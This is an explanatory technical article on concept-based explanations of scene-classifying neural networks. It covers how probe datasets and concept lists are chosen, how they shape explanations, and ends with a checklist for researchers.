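# Explaining scene classifiers with named concepts: how the concepts are chosen and how many people can follow

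## What it means to explain "bedroom" by "bed" and "pillow"

A scene classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a type of place, such as bedroom, kitchen or airport. The scene classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, programs with millions of numerical settings that are adjusted by training on labelled photographs. Inspecting those settings reveals almost nothing about why a network labelled a particular photograph "bedroom". Concept-based explanations account for the label in everyday words. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises the scene class "bedroom" from the concepts "bed" and "pillow".

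The words in an explanation come from a concept list that researchers fix in advance. A concept is a named, visible thing or property that people can label in images, such as a bed, a pillow, the sky or the colour red. If "duvet" is not on the list, no explanation can mention duvets, however strongly they affect the classifier's output.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues say in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* that a good explanation should represent the network's operation faithfully and be simple enough for a person to understand. Much of the later work concerns how hard it is to do both.

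### From pixels to a prediction

The usual test case is Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 scene types. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (*Places*, 2016) gathered the images through web searches, then paid online workers to check the labels. The standard version has 1,803,460 training images, with between 3,068 and 5,000 for each type. A network trained on them processes a new photograph in five steps.

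1. The photograph enters as a grid of pixel colours. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, or units, across the grid. Each unit computes a number at every position, high where the local pattern fits, and so produces a map of its responses.
2. Further layers do the same to the maps of the layer before. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, units in early layers respond to edges and textures, and units in late layers respond to parts of scenes such as beds, chairs and buildings.
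3. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each map over all positions. The resulting list of averages is the feature vector. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network that several of the main studies try to explain, it has 512 entries.
4. The final layer holds one list of weights for each scene type. It multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is the class score.
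5. A function called softmax turns the 365 class scores into probabilities that add up to one. The scene type with the highest probability is the prediction.

In symbols, with features a₁ to a₅₁₂, the fourth step for "bedroom" is

score(bedroom) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂ + b

where the weights w and the constant b belong to "bedroom" alone. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If there were only two scene types, and "bedroom" scored 4 and "hotel room" scored 3 (invented figures), the probabilities would be 73% and 27%. Some older networks, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, put extra layers between the maps and the scores instead of averaging, but their last step is the same kind of weighted sum.

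The baseline networks of 2016 ranked the correct scene type first for about 55% of test photographs and in the top five for about 85%. Some of the errors come from ambiguous labels, since a photograph can show a field shading into a forest, and two people may reasonably name the same room differently. For one picture labelled "aquarium", the network's top predictions were restaurant, ice cream parlor and coffee shop. An explanation has to account for "restaurant" here, because it explains the network's output whether or not that output is correct.

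### The simplest explanation

Places365 photographs carry a scene label and nothing about beds or pillows. To connect outputs with concepts, researchers need a probe dataset: images that people have labelled with concepts, usually not the training images. ADE20k is a common choice. They run the trained network on every probe image, record what comes out, and look for a simple rule that gets from the concept labels to the same outputs. Such a rule is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier. Usually it is a weighted sum, as in this one with invented weights:

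bedroom score ≈ −2 + 3 × (bed present) + 1 × (pillow present)

Suppose a surrogate scores a photograph as 3 × bed + 1 × pillow − 2, where each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A photograph with a bed and a pillow gets 2, one with only a bed gets 1, one with only a pillow gets −1, and one with neither gets −2. If the surrogate predicts "bedroom" for any score above zero, a bed is enough, but a pillow alone is not. Surrogates fitted to real networks are longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a 37-concept surrogate for a bedroom photograph, and many of those concepts count against "bedroom".

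Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the classifier does. An explanation can be required to match only the predicted scene type, or all the class scores, which is harder. Understandability is how well a person can read and use the explanation. It depends on the number of concepts and on their form. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that people reason more easily with "a bed is present" than with "the probability of a bed is 0.74".

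The two-concept surrogate is about as easy to understand as an explanation can be. It is probably not very faithful, because hotel rooms and youth hostels also have beds and pillows, so the surrogate gives them the same 2 points as bedrooms. Adding "desk", "suitcase" or "bunk ladder" might separate them, but would make the formula longer.

The same formula can explain a single photograph or a whole class. Its weights, +3 and +1, describe how the surrogate treats bedrooms in general. For one photograph with a bed and no pillow, the explanation shrinks to "bed, +3". Researchers call explanations of one image local and explanations of a class, or of the whole network, global. For example, a network classified an ox as a "dalmatian", and *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a paper on concept explanations, attributes more than half of the dalmatian score to the concept "spotted". This local explanation accounts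 for the mistake, but it does not show how much spots count across all the pictures that the network calls dalmatians. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, consider global explanations more informative for judging a network's robustness and deciding whether to deploy it. They add that global explanations are much more exposed to misleading correlations, because they summarise many images.

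### What names add to a heatmap

The older and still common way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the photograph that raised the score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed how to get one from the final layer's own weights. Each feature is the average of a map, so a weighted sum of features equals the average of a weighted sum of maps. Write fₖ(x, y) for the response of unit k at position (x, y), and wₖ for its "bedroom" weight. Then

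M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

is the contribution of that position, and the average of M over the image is the bedroom score, leaving aside the constant. Stretched to the size of the photograph, M is the heatmap.

Suppose it glows over the bed. The reason could be the shape of the headboard, the pillows, the texture of the quilt or simply a large pale rectangle, and the heatmap looks the same in every case. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show the problem on a network that guesses people's ages. For three faces, of a small child, a young adult and an old person, the heatmaps all highlight the eyes. When the researchers looked up which units had contributed and which pictures those units respond to, they read the evidence as large irides for the child, visible white of the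 eye for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the old person. (They interpreted the units themselves, from example pictures, so these names did not come from a fixed list.)

Naming concepts also lets an explanation divide the classifier's score among them. For one living-room photograph, Zhou and colleagues attribute 24.8% of the score to "wall", 9.3% to "sofa" and 6.25% to "table", with smaller shares for other concepts. The remaining 40.2% is a residual that the listed concepts do not account for. A heatmap has no such residual because it does not identify concepts. An explanation can now use both names and maps. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) converts an existing network into one that computes a separate map for each named concept and classifies from those maps.

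### Three meanings of "because of the bed"

A person who says "it said bedroom because of the bed" may mean any of three things. The first is that the label "bed" predicts the output, meaning that across the probe images, the network tends to output "bedroom" where people marked a bed. The second is that the network represents beds internally, so that some part of its computation responds to beds and not to other things. The third is that removing the bed would change the output. One of these can be true without the others, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

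A probe dataset might show a bedside lamp next to every bed and nowhere else. If a network's bedroom score depends only on the lamp, the label "bed" will predict its output perfectly on this dataset. But the network will still output "bedroom" if someone paints out the bed and leaves the lamp.

Fitting a surrogate on these images cannot expose the error. A surrogate with weight 3 on "bed", one with weight 3 on "lamp" and one with 1.5 on each produce identical scores for every probe image, because the two labels never differ. If the concept list has no entry for bedside lamps, the full weight goes to "bed". Ramaswamy and colleagues concede in a footnote that the explanations they study are purely correlational, and they hope that future methods will be causal.

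Goyal and colleagues built a small version of this trap. They trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training data, the network learned to go by orientation alone: when the researchers flipped a bar's colour and kept everything else fixed, the prediction stayed the same. Their measure of a concept's effect is the average output when someone sets the concept to present, minus the average output when someone sets it to absent:

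effect of C = E[ f(image) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(image) | do(C = 0) ]

The "do" means intervening on C rather than selecting images that happen to contain it. The effect of colour was zero, but TCAV, a widely used method that scores how sensitive a class is to a concept, gave colour an importance of 1.0. When Goyal and colleagues balanced the colours in the training images, TCAV also gave zero, so the correlation between colour and class probably caused the earlier score.

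#### Does the network represent beds?

There is good evidence that scene classifiers develop something like bed detectors without being given labels for beds. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found a unit in a Places365 network that responds most strongly to beds. When they switched it off by setting its weights and constant to zero, overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 15% on bedrooms and 23% on youth hostels, so the network does use the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, report the same pattern for ski resorts in a larger network. When they switched off the four most important of 512 units, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell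 from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

A more common but weaker form of evidence comes from training a simple detector on the network's internal numbers. If the detector picks out images with beds, researchers often conclude that the network represents beds. But if lamps appeared in exactly the images that contain beds, the detector could work perfectly by responding to lamps. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that detectors of this type often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

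#### Would removing the bed change the output?

The direct way to test whether a network relies on the bed is to remove it from the photograph. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) ran a similar test on photographs in which people had outlined every object. They removed one object at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the correct score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In the smallest versions that the network still classified as bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. This is strong evidence that beds matter to this network, but it only shows that the bed was needed once almost everything else was gone. In the full photograph, the wardrobe, curtains and lamp might have been enough for a correct prediction without it.

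Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, turn this distinction into two definitions. One explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the other listed concepts are erased. The other is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. For example, the bed alone might be enough to preserve the prediction "bedroom", while changing it might require erasing both the bed and the pillows. The researchers erase concepts from the feature vector, not from the photograph.

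Image editing is now good enough to use on the photograph itself. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that accepts images to propose names for what is in the picture, a second model to outline each named thing, and a third to paint it out and fill the gap plausibly. It then measures how far the classifier's confidence in its original prediction falls. For a ResNet18, erasing the most influential item in each image lowered confidence by 96% on average. That average should be read with some caution because it isn't adjusted for the size of the erased item, and a bed can take up half of a bedroom photograph.

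An edit meant to change one concept can also change others. Painting out a bed usually removes the pillows too. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a subtler case with generated faces. Editing an attribute other than age can slightly change the apparent age of a person who is close to the border between young and old, and the explanation then wrongly lists the edited attribute as the cause of the changed prediction.

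### Who wants such an explanation

A developer looking for faults wants to know whether the network will fail on new pictures. Zhou and colleagues found a network that correctly labelled one photograph as a crosswalk and another as a market, with "airplane" among the main contributors to the first label and "sofa" among those to the second. Both labels would count as correct in an accuracy figure. To investigate such cases, the developer needs a global explanation of the network and will accept a long list of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that an explanation that reproduces all the class scores serves this purpose better than one that reproduces only the top class, since a near miss between "bedroom" and "hotel room" can also help the developer find faults.

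A lay user has one photograph and one prediction, and wants to know whether to believe the prediction. The user cannot retrain the network and has little use for 365 scores. A few concepts, each present or absent, will do, and an explanation that matches only the predicted scene type may be faithful enough. But the lay user is also the reader most likely to take "because of the bed" as a claim about what the network would predict without the bed. A developer can test that claim by painting out the bed and running the network again, but the user usually has only the explanation.

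## Choosing the labelled images and the concept list

Marking concepts in photographs is slow work, so few probe datasets exist, and researchers have mostly accepted whatever concept list came with the images. Ramaswamy and colleagues write in *Overlooked Factors* that the available labels have dictated the choice of probe dataset almost entirely. For scenes this has meant Broden, or parts of it. (Its counterpart for fine-grained classes is CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird.)

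### Broden and its parts

Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, first appeared in *Network Dissection* (2017), which also introduced a method for naming single units inside a network. The method needs labelled examples of everything a unit might respond to, from colours to whole scenes, and no existing dataset had them all. The researchers therefore combined five datasets: ADE20k, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces (for materials) and the Describable Textures Dataset. Broden holds over 60,000 images, according to *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019).

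Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* how they merged the vocabularies of five datasets. They gave each concept a single English word, joined synonyms, and ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They also excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black". Software added the colour names. Finally, the researchers dropped every label with fewer than ten examples, which left 1,197 concepts.

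| Kind of concept | Number | Average examples per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The numbers add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one kind. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results depend on this vocabulary. A unit that responds to something familiar will still score badly if Broden has no word for it.

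ADE20k is the part that matters most for scenes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, collected about 25,000 photographs covering 900 types of scene, and one expert annotator outlined and named the things in them. The annotator had no fixed list and added a name whenever something new turned up, which was still happening about once in every 300 outlines at the end. The result was 3,169 names, 2,693 for objects and background (such as grass or sky) and 476 for parts of objects. Many occur only a few times in the collection.

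Six months later, the same annotator redid 61 of the photographs and gave 82.4% of the pixels the same label as before. About a third of the disagreement came from naming, as when a "palm tree" became a "tree" or a big "car" became a "truck". Another third came from objects outlined in only one version, and the rest from imprecise outlines. Two outside annotators differed from the expert on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. The one with the lower figure differed mostly because they had outlined fewer objects than the expert.

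These slips carry over when researchers turn outlines into presence labels. "No pillow" in the data can mean that there was no pillow, or that the annotator skipped it or called it a cushion. The problem is worst for parts, because the annotator labelled them exhaustively only in the 2,000 validation images. In the training images, a missing "headboard" label is therefore weak evidence that the scene had no headboard.

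Pascal began as a benchmark for recognising 20 kinds of object, including dogs, buses and horses, and others labelled the backgrounds later. The photographs still centre on those 20 kinds, so a bedroom appears in Pascal mainly because it contains one of them, such as a person or a cat.

### From 1,197 concepts to 112

Researchers choose concepts for scene classifiers by starting from Broden and filtering it, mostly by how many examples each concept has. Nobody has derived a concept list from a theory of what such classifiers need.

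| Concepts left | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1,197 | All Broden labels |
| 660 | Objects and parts with at least 10 examples |
| 309 | Labels found in at least 20 ADE20k training images |
| 112 | Objects and parts found in at least 150 ADE20k training images |

Network Dissection uses the full list, and Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which produced the living-room percentages in the previous section, uses the 660. The ten-example requirement can't explain much of that first cut, because every Broden label already meets it. Most of the reduction must come from leaving out scenes, colours, materials and textures. Scenes have to be left out anyway, because explaining "bedroom" by the label "bedroom" would be circular.

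The two shorter lists come from one research group. *UFO*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, uses the list of 309 concepts. *ELUDE*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), uses the list of 112 for coarse classifiers, such as one that only separates indoor from outdoor scenes, but the list of 660 for the full set of 365 scene types. Studies of bird classifiers also often use 112 concepts, but that is a coincidence. People can cope with about 32 concepts at most, so even the shortest list is far too long to show anyone in full, and explanations have to use a selection from it.

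A frequency threshold protects against weights based on only a few images. Both studies train on 11,839 ADE20k images and split the rest equally between tuning and testing. A concept with 20 training images will have about seven in each of the other two sets, and perhaps one or two of those will show the relevant scene type, so there is almost no way to check the weight the surrogate gives that concept. A concept with 150 training images will have about 50 in each of the other sets.

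A high threshold excludes rare objects, which are often the ones that help identify a scene. An ice rink, for example, is rare in a general collection of photographs but close to decisive for a hockey arena. Zhou and colleagues likewise say that rare object classes in ADE20k may be important for interpreting a scene. With a high threshold, explanations rely more on walls, floors and sky, and less on the objects a person would mention first.

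A concept's frequency still matters after the filter. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared which of the remaining concepts appeared in different kinds of explanation. Explanations that used plain presence labels tended to contain concepts that were more common, larger in the image and easier to detect. The researchers reason that a presence label for a rare concept is nearly always 0 and so carries little information. A detector's score, however, varies from image to image even when the concept is rare.

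#### Removing correlated concepts

When two labels always occur together, like the bed and the bedside lamp in the previous section, one remedy is to keep only one of them. *UFO* does this greedily, deciding on one concept at a time without revisiting earlier decisions.

1. Compute the correlation between every pair of concepts over the probe images.
2. Find the value that 90% of the pairs fall below, and make it the threshold.
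3. Go through the concepts in some order. Keep a concept if its correlation with every concept already kept is no higher than the threshold. Otherwise drop it.

For presence labels, the correlation has a simple form. If A occurs in a share p(A) of images, B in a share p(B), and both in a share p(AB), then

r = [ p(AB) − p(A)p(B) ] / √[ p(A)(1 − p(A)) p(B)(1 − p(B)) ]

In an invented set of 1,000 images, 100 show a bed, 60 of those also show a headboard, and no headboard appears without a bed. The correlation between bed and headboard is 0.76. If 200 images show a lamp and 60 of them also show a bed, the correlation between bed and lamp is 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 keeps "lamp" but only one of "bed" and "headboard". If "headboard" comes up first, it excludes "bed", and every later explanation of a bedroom will contain headboards and no beds.

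The threshold is also relative, so a tenth of all pairs always lie above it, however weakly the concepts are correlated. A typical concept among the 309 is therefore above the threshold with about 30 others. The filter still misses some pairs that a person would call redundant. For example, one of the bedroom explanations in *UFO* contains both "bed" and "pillow".

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that correlations computed from people's labels were very different from those computed from the scores of trained detectors, so they made a separate list for each way of encoding concepts. This is reasonable, but when explanations with different encodings disagree, some of the disagreement may come from the lists.

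Correlated concepts can also cause errors in detectors. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) studies networks that predict concepts and then classify from them. It shows mathematically how correlations between concepts can lead such a network to predict a concept from the wrong part of the image, such as a pillow because it has detected a bed. In its experiments, more varied training images only partly reduced the problem. Deleting "pillow" from the list would hide this error without changing the network.

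### The same classifier, two sets of photographs

How much does the choice of images matter? In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept one classifier fixed, a ResNet18 trained on Places365, and explained it twice. The first time they used 19,733 photographs from ADE20k, the second time 10,103 from Pascal. Both sets have labels for objects and parts. On each, they fitted a surrogate to the classifier's predictions, with a penalty that favours short formulas. These are the concepts with the largest weights for five of the ten scene types that they drew at random:

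| Scene type | Explained on ADE20k | Explained on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
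| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

(In the paper's introduction, the hockey arena has a "skate-board" where the table of results has a "scoreboard".)

Bed is the only concept that appears in both explanations for bedrooms, and the two explanations for hockey arenas have no concepts in common. Both runs used the same classifier, so none of these differences comes from the classifier.

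The photographs largely explain these results. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, which is probably why "dog" appears in the explanation of "corn field". Ramaswamy and colleagues show samples from both sets in their supplement. ADE20k's bedroom pictures tend to show the whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room around them. The concept "lamp" cannot help to explain "bedroom" on pictures that leave out the lamp.

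But the swap changes both the pictures and the vocabulary, and the table alone can't separate their effects. If Pascal has few or no labels for ice rinks, then "plaything" and "road" are the best concepts available in its list. The table also doesn't show how much the explanations would vary even without a change of dataset. Splitting ADE20k into random halves and explaining the classifier on each would measure that variation, and might well produce some of the smaller differences, such as "tapestry" against "frame".

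#### Names for single units

The researchers repeated the swap with Network Dissection. For each unit, this method finds the concept whose outlines best overlap the areas where the unit responds strongly. The score is the shared area divided by the total area either covers, and a unit gets a name only if the score exceeds 0.04. 123 units got a name from both datasets. The two names were very different for 60 of these units according to the main text of *Overlooked Factors*, or 69 according to its appendix. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

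A unit may respond to several things, so both names could be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring each of the 69 units for its other name as well. Only 7 passed the threshold for both. They conclude that such units are not the main reason for the mismatch.

That check is weaker than it looks because the two datasets use different words for some objects. ADE20k labels a bus "autobus" and an aeroplane "plane". Thirteen of the 69 units are named "bus" or "airplane" on Pascal, and all thirteen score exactly zero for that name on ADE20k, probably because ADE20k has no regions with that label. Two units are called "car" on ADE20k and "bus" on Pascal, and they may simply respond to vehicles. The names still changed with the dataset, but the units may be less erratic than the count suggests.

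#### Directions for shared concepts

The cleanest part of the experiment concerns concept vectors, because here the names stay the same. The researchers took 32 concepts that occur in at least 1% of images and trained a detector for each, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal. A detector of this kind is a weighted sum of the network's 512 features, and its list of weights is the concept vector. (TCAV, the sensitivity method from the previous section, relies on such vectors.)

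The detectors worked. If you take one image with the concept and one without, the detector gives the higher score to the right one about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. To compare the two vectors u and v for a concept, the researchers used the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₅₁₂v₅₁₂) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average over the 32 concepts was about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text, 0.087 in its table). Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so for many concepts the two vectors were barely more alike than random ones. "Ceiling" had the highest cosine, 0.267. "Sofa" had a cosine of −0.009, although both sofa detectors were right more than 90% of the time.

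Two good detectors of the same thing can point in unrelated directions. Suppose that one feature responds to upholstery and another to living rooms. In photographs of whole rooms, most sofas stand in living rooms, so a detector can do well with the living-room feature alone, and its vector is (0, 1). In close-ups of cats on sofas, little of the living room is visible, so the detector has to rely on upholstery, and its vector is (1, 0). The cosine between the two vectors is 0. Each vector captures what separates pictures with sofas from pictures without them in one dataset, which is less than most people would take "the network's concept of a sofa" to mean.

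Comparing vectors learned from random halves of the same dataset would help here too. With 512 features and a few hundred positive examples, many different weightings detect a concept about equally well, so two such vectors might also differ a good deal. Whether or not they do, a concept vector from a single probe dataset is weak evidence about how the network represents the concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in its probe dataset, and they recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training images. For a classifier trained on Places365, this is a reason to choose ADE20k, whose photographs show whole scenes and come partly from the Places collection.

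### The best attainable match

"Resembles" is vague, so the same researchers propose a way to measure it. The classifier's predictions on the probe images are recorded, and its final layer is replaced with a new one trained on those images to reproduce the predictions. The new layer can use all 512 features, named or not. The share of predictions it reproduces on held-out probe images is the best attainable match.

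A surrogate with every feature available reproduced 63.7% of the Places365 classifier's predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier tested on photographs much like its training images. A surrogate that reproduces 60% of the scene predictions on ADE20k should therefore be compared with 75.7%, not 100%, because most of what it misses would be missed even with every feature available.

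Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far in calling this figure a strict upper bound, because a surrogate with a few dozen concepts could in principle exceed it. The features contain all the information needed, since the discarded final layer would reproduce 100% of the predictions from them. The refitted layer falls short because it has to learn about 187,000 weights from the probe images, and the smaller surrogate has far less to learn. ADE20k has roughly 32 training images per scene type on average and Pascal about 17, so some of the gap between 75.7% and 63.7% may come from Pascal's smaller size.

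The match doesn't depend only on the size of the layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in *ELUDE* that the match on ADE20k is 97.7% for a classifier with two classes (indoor and outdoor), but only 78.0% for one with 16 broad categories. The 16-class layer has a small fraction of the weights of the 365-class layer but does hardly any better. One likely reason is that ADE20k has many images of homes and hotels but few of some other categories, and a refitted layer can't learn a category with hardly any examples.

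The best attainable match takes minutes to compute, and researchers can use it to spot an unsuitable probe dataset before they start to interpret weights.

### Are the concepts harder to detect than the scenes?

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network first detects a toilet and a bathtub, then concludes that the scene is a bathroom. If so, toilets should be at least as easy for it to detect as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this and found that such concepts are usually harder to detect than the scenes they are used to explain.

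They measured learnability by average precision. Sort all images by a detector's score, highest first. At each image that really contains the concept, note what share of the images so far contain it, and average these shares. A perfect detector gets 100%. The trouble is that rare things get lower values even when the detector is equally good, so the researchers normalised the measure, treating every concept and class as if it occurred in one image out of 365. If a detector finds a share h of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, its precision at an assumed frequency π is

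precision = hπ / [ hπ + f(1 − π) ]

With h = 80%, f = 1% and π = 1/365, the precision is 18%. The same detector would have a precision of 90% for something found in one in ten images. Low precision is therefore normal for something this rare, and guessing would give a precision of about 0.3%.

The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for Places365 scene types. The gap was wider for birds, with 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The researchers also looked at ten random scene types and the five concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition ranked highest for each. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to detect than the scene they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%.

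Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are learnable, though learnability doesn't guarantee correctness, and they advise using only concepts that are more learnable than the class. The measurements are useful, but I think most readers would find the inference less convincing once they saw how the numbers arise.

The comparison is uneven. The figures for scenes come from the Places365 network, all of which was trained on thousands of photographs per scene type. The figures for concepts come from simple detectors added to a different network, which was trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a general collection of object photographs. The researchers note that using features from a Places365 network made no significant difference, but the number of examples remains a problem. They trained a detector for any concept with more than ten positive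 images, so the rarest had perhaps seven training images.

Small objects are at a further disadvantage. The last maps in a ResNet18 have 7 × 7 positions, so a tap that fills one position contributes only a forty-ninth of the average that the detector receives. Naming is also a problem because Broden has "countertop", "counter" and "work surface" as separate concepts, so a countertop detector is penalised for responding to a kitchen work surface.

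Even with fair measurements, a class can be easier to detect than anything it is built from. Suppose a network has five crude detectors for bathroom fixtures, and each one fires in 60% of bathrooms and 10% of other rooms, independently of the others. The rule "at least three of the five" then picks out 68% of bathrooms and only 0.9% of other rooms, so it is better than any single detector on both counts. Weak evidence normally adds up this way, though the gain would be smaller with real detectors because they make some of their mistakes together.

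The proposed rule also gives strange results on the researchers' own table. It leaves no concepts for "bathroom" and only "shanties" for an indoor shop. For "art gallery", which scores 27.4%, it removes "painting" (10.5%) and "sculpture" (0.7%) and keeps only "binder" (42.6%). Concepts like "binder" and "shanties" probably score well because their few examples come from very similar pictures.

Low learnability is still a good reason for suspicion, especially when an explanation relies on detectors instead of people's labels. A "bathtub" detector that can barely find bathtubs may be responding to bathrooms, which would make the explanation circular. Removing the bathtub from the picture is a better test of whether the network uses it than comparing two precision scores.

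### Other ways to get a list

#### Core concepts from a knowledge base

In *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) take everyday knowledge about what belongs in a scene, such as a bedroom, from ConceptNet, a public database of facts linking ordinary words. They define two kinds of core concept for a scene.

Scoping core concepts are those that ConceptNet links to a scene and that also appear in its labelled images. For a bedroom, they include bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp. Identifier core concepts, such as "bed" and "nightstand" for a bedroom, form a shorter list meant to set one scene apart from the others. To get this list, the researchers add the scene's two most common labels, whether or not ConceptNet has them, and keep only concepts that appear in at least a certain percentage of the scene's images.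 They set that percentage as high as possible without giving two scenes the same list.

They tested the lists on photographs that a classifier had got wrong. For each photograph, they collected the concepts that the network's units had picked up and checked whether these covered more of the core list for the predicted scene than of the list for the true scene. The concepts covered more of the predicted scene's list in 78.5% of the errors with scoping concepts, 51.4% with identifier concepts, and 43.0% with the ten most common labels, so the shorter identifier list does not help much here.

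Guan and colleagues also merge near-synonyms, such as "chair" and "armchair", by grouping words that are close together in ConceptNet. Reducing the labels to 168 groups improved the overlap between units and their names by 26% in relative terms. For synonyms, merging seems better than the greedy filter because the merged concept keeps the examples of both words.

Core concepts describe bedrooms, but the classifier may have learned something else. In the previous section, a network labelled a photograph "crosswalk" partly because of "airplane". No sensible database links crosswalks to aeroplanes, so a list of core concepts would have hidden the fault. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the labelled concepts, then looked at the pictures that produced the strongest response in what those concepts left unexplained. They found groups such as bowling alleys and castle-like buildings, which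 a person can name and add to the list.

#### Lists written by language models

A language model can write a concept list in minutes. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses phrases that the language model GPT-3 wrote for an earlier method. The paper's method explains CLIP, a network that matches photographs to written phrases. It needs no labelled images because CLIP turns each phrase into a direction. The list for Places365 proved too limited, so the researchers merged it with 4,751 phrases written for ImageNet.

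They also measured how the length of the list affects the match, using 100 object types. With 250 randomly chosen phrases, the explanation agreed with CLIP on 69% of predictions. With 1,000 it agreed on 89%, and with all 4,751 on 92.9%. A careful choice of 250 would presumably beat a random one, but agreement clearly improves as the list grows, and the longer lists are too long for a person to read.

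Some of the phrases are also odd. The ten that contributed most to one "maple tree" prediction included "a golf course" and "a cemetery on the property". Without labelled images, it is hard to tell whether CLIP associates maples with cemeteries or whether the direction for that phrase has little to do with cemeteries.

#### Labels supplied by multimodal models

The other option is to keep a human list and let a model label the images. Researchers would no longer need Broden, because they could label whatever kind of photographs the classifier was trained for. In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested four fairly small open models that accept images. The researchers drew a red box around an object or part and asked each model to name it in one word.

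On Pascal-Part, where the models could choose from a short list of names, the best of the four correctly named 88.6% of objects and 51.1% of parts. ADE20k has about 3,000 names, too many for the prompt, so the models gave free-form answers and a program matched each one to the nearest name on the list. The best model on ADE20k correctly named 26.6% of objects and 43.7% of parts.

The ADE20k figure probably understates what the model could recognise. Only exact matches counted, so "bus" for "autobus" could fail, and one-word answers don't suit labels such as "swivel chair". Performance also rose steadily with model size, and much stronger models now exist. But Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues supplied the boxes. A model that labels a probe dataset on its own also has to find the objects and, just as important for presence labels, detect when an object is absent.

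### A checklist

1. Choose probe images of the kind that the explanation will be applied to. Look at a sample for each scene type, and compare how often the main concepts occur.
2. Refit the final layer on the probe images and report the best attainable match next to the surrogate's own.
3. Publish the full concept list with the rule that produced it and the number of examples for each concept, including how many fall within the scene being explained.
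4. Merge synonyms before counting, filtering or comparing datasets.
5. When a correlated concept goes, record which remaining concept now stands in for it.
6. Repeat the explanation on random halves of the probe dataset and, if possible, on a second dataset. Put little trust in concepts that come and go.
7. Report learnability along with the number of examples and the typical size of the object. Investigate a low score before deleting the concept.
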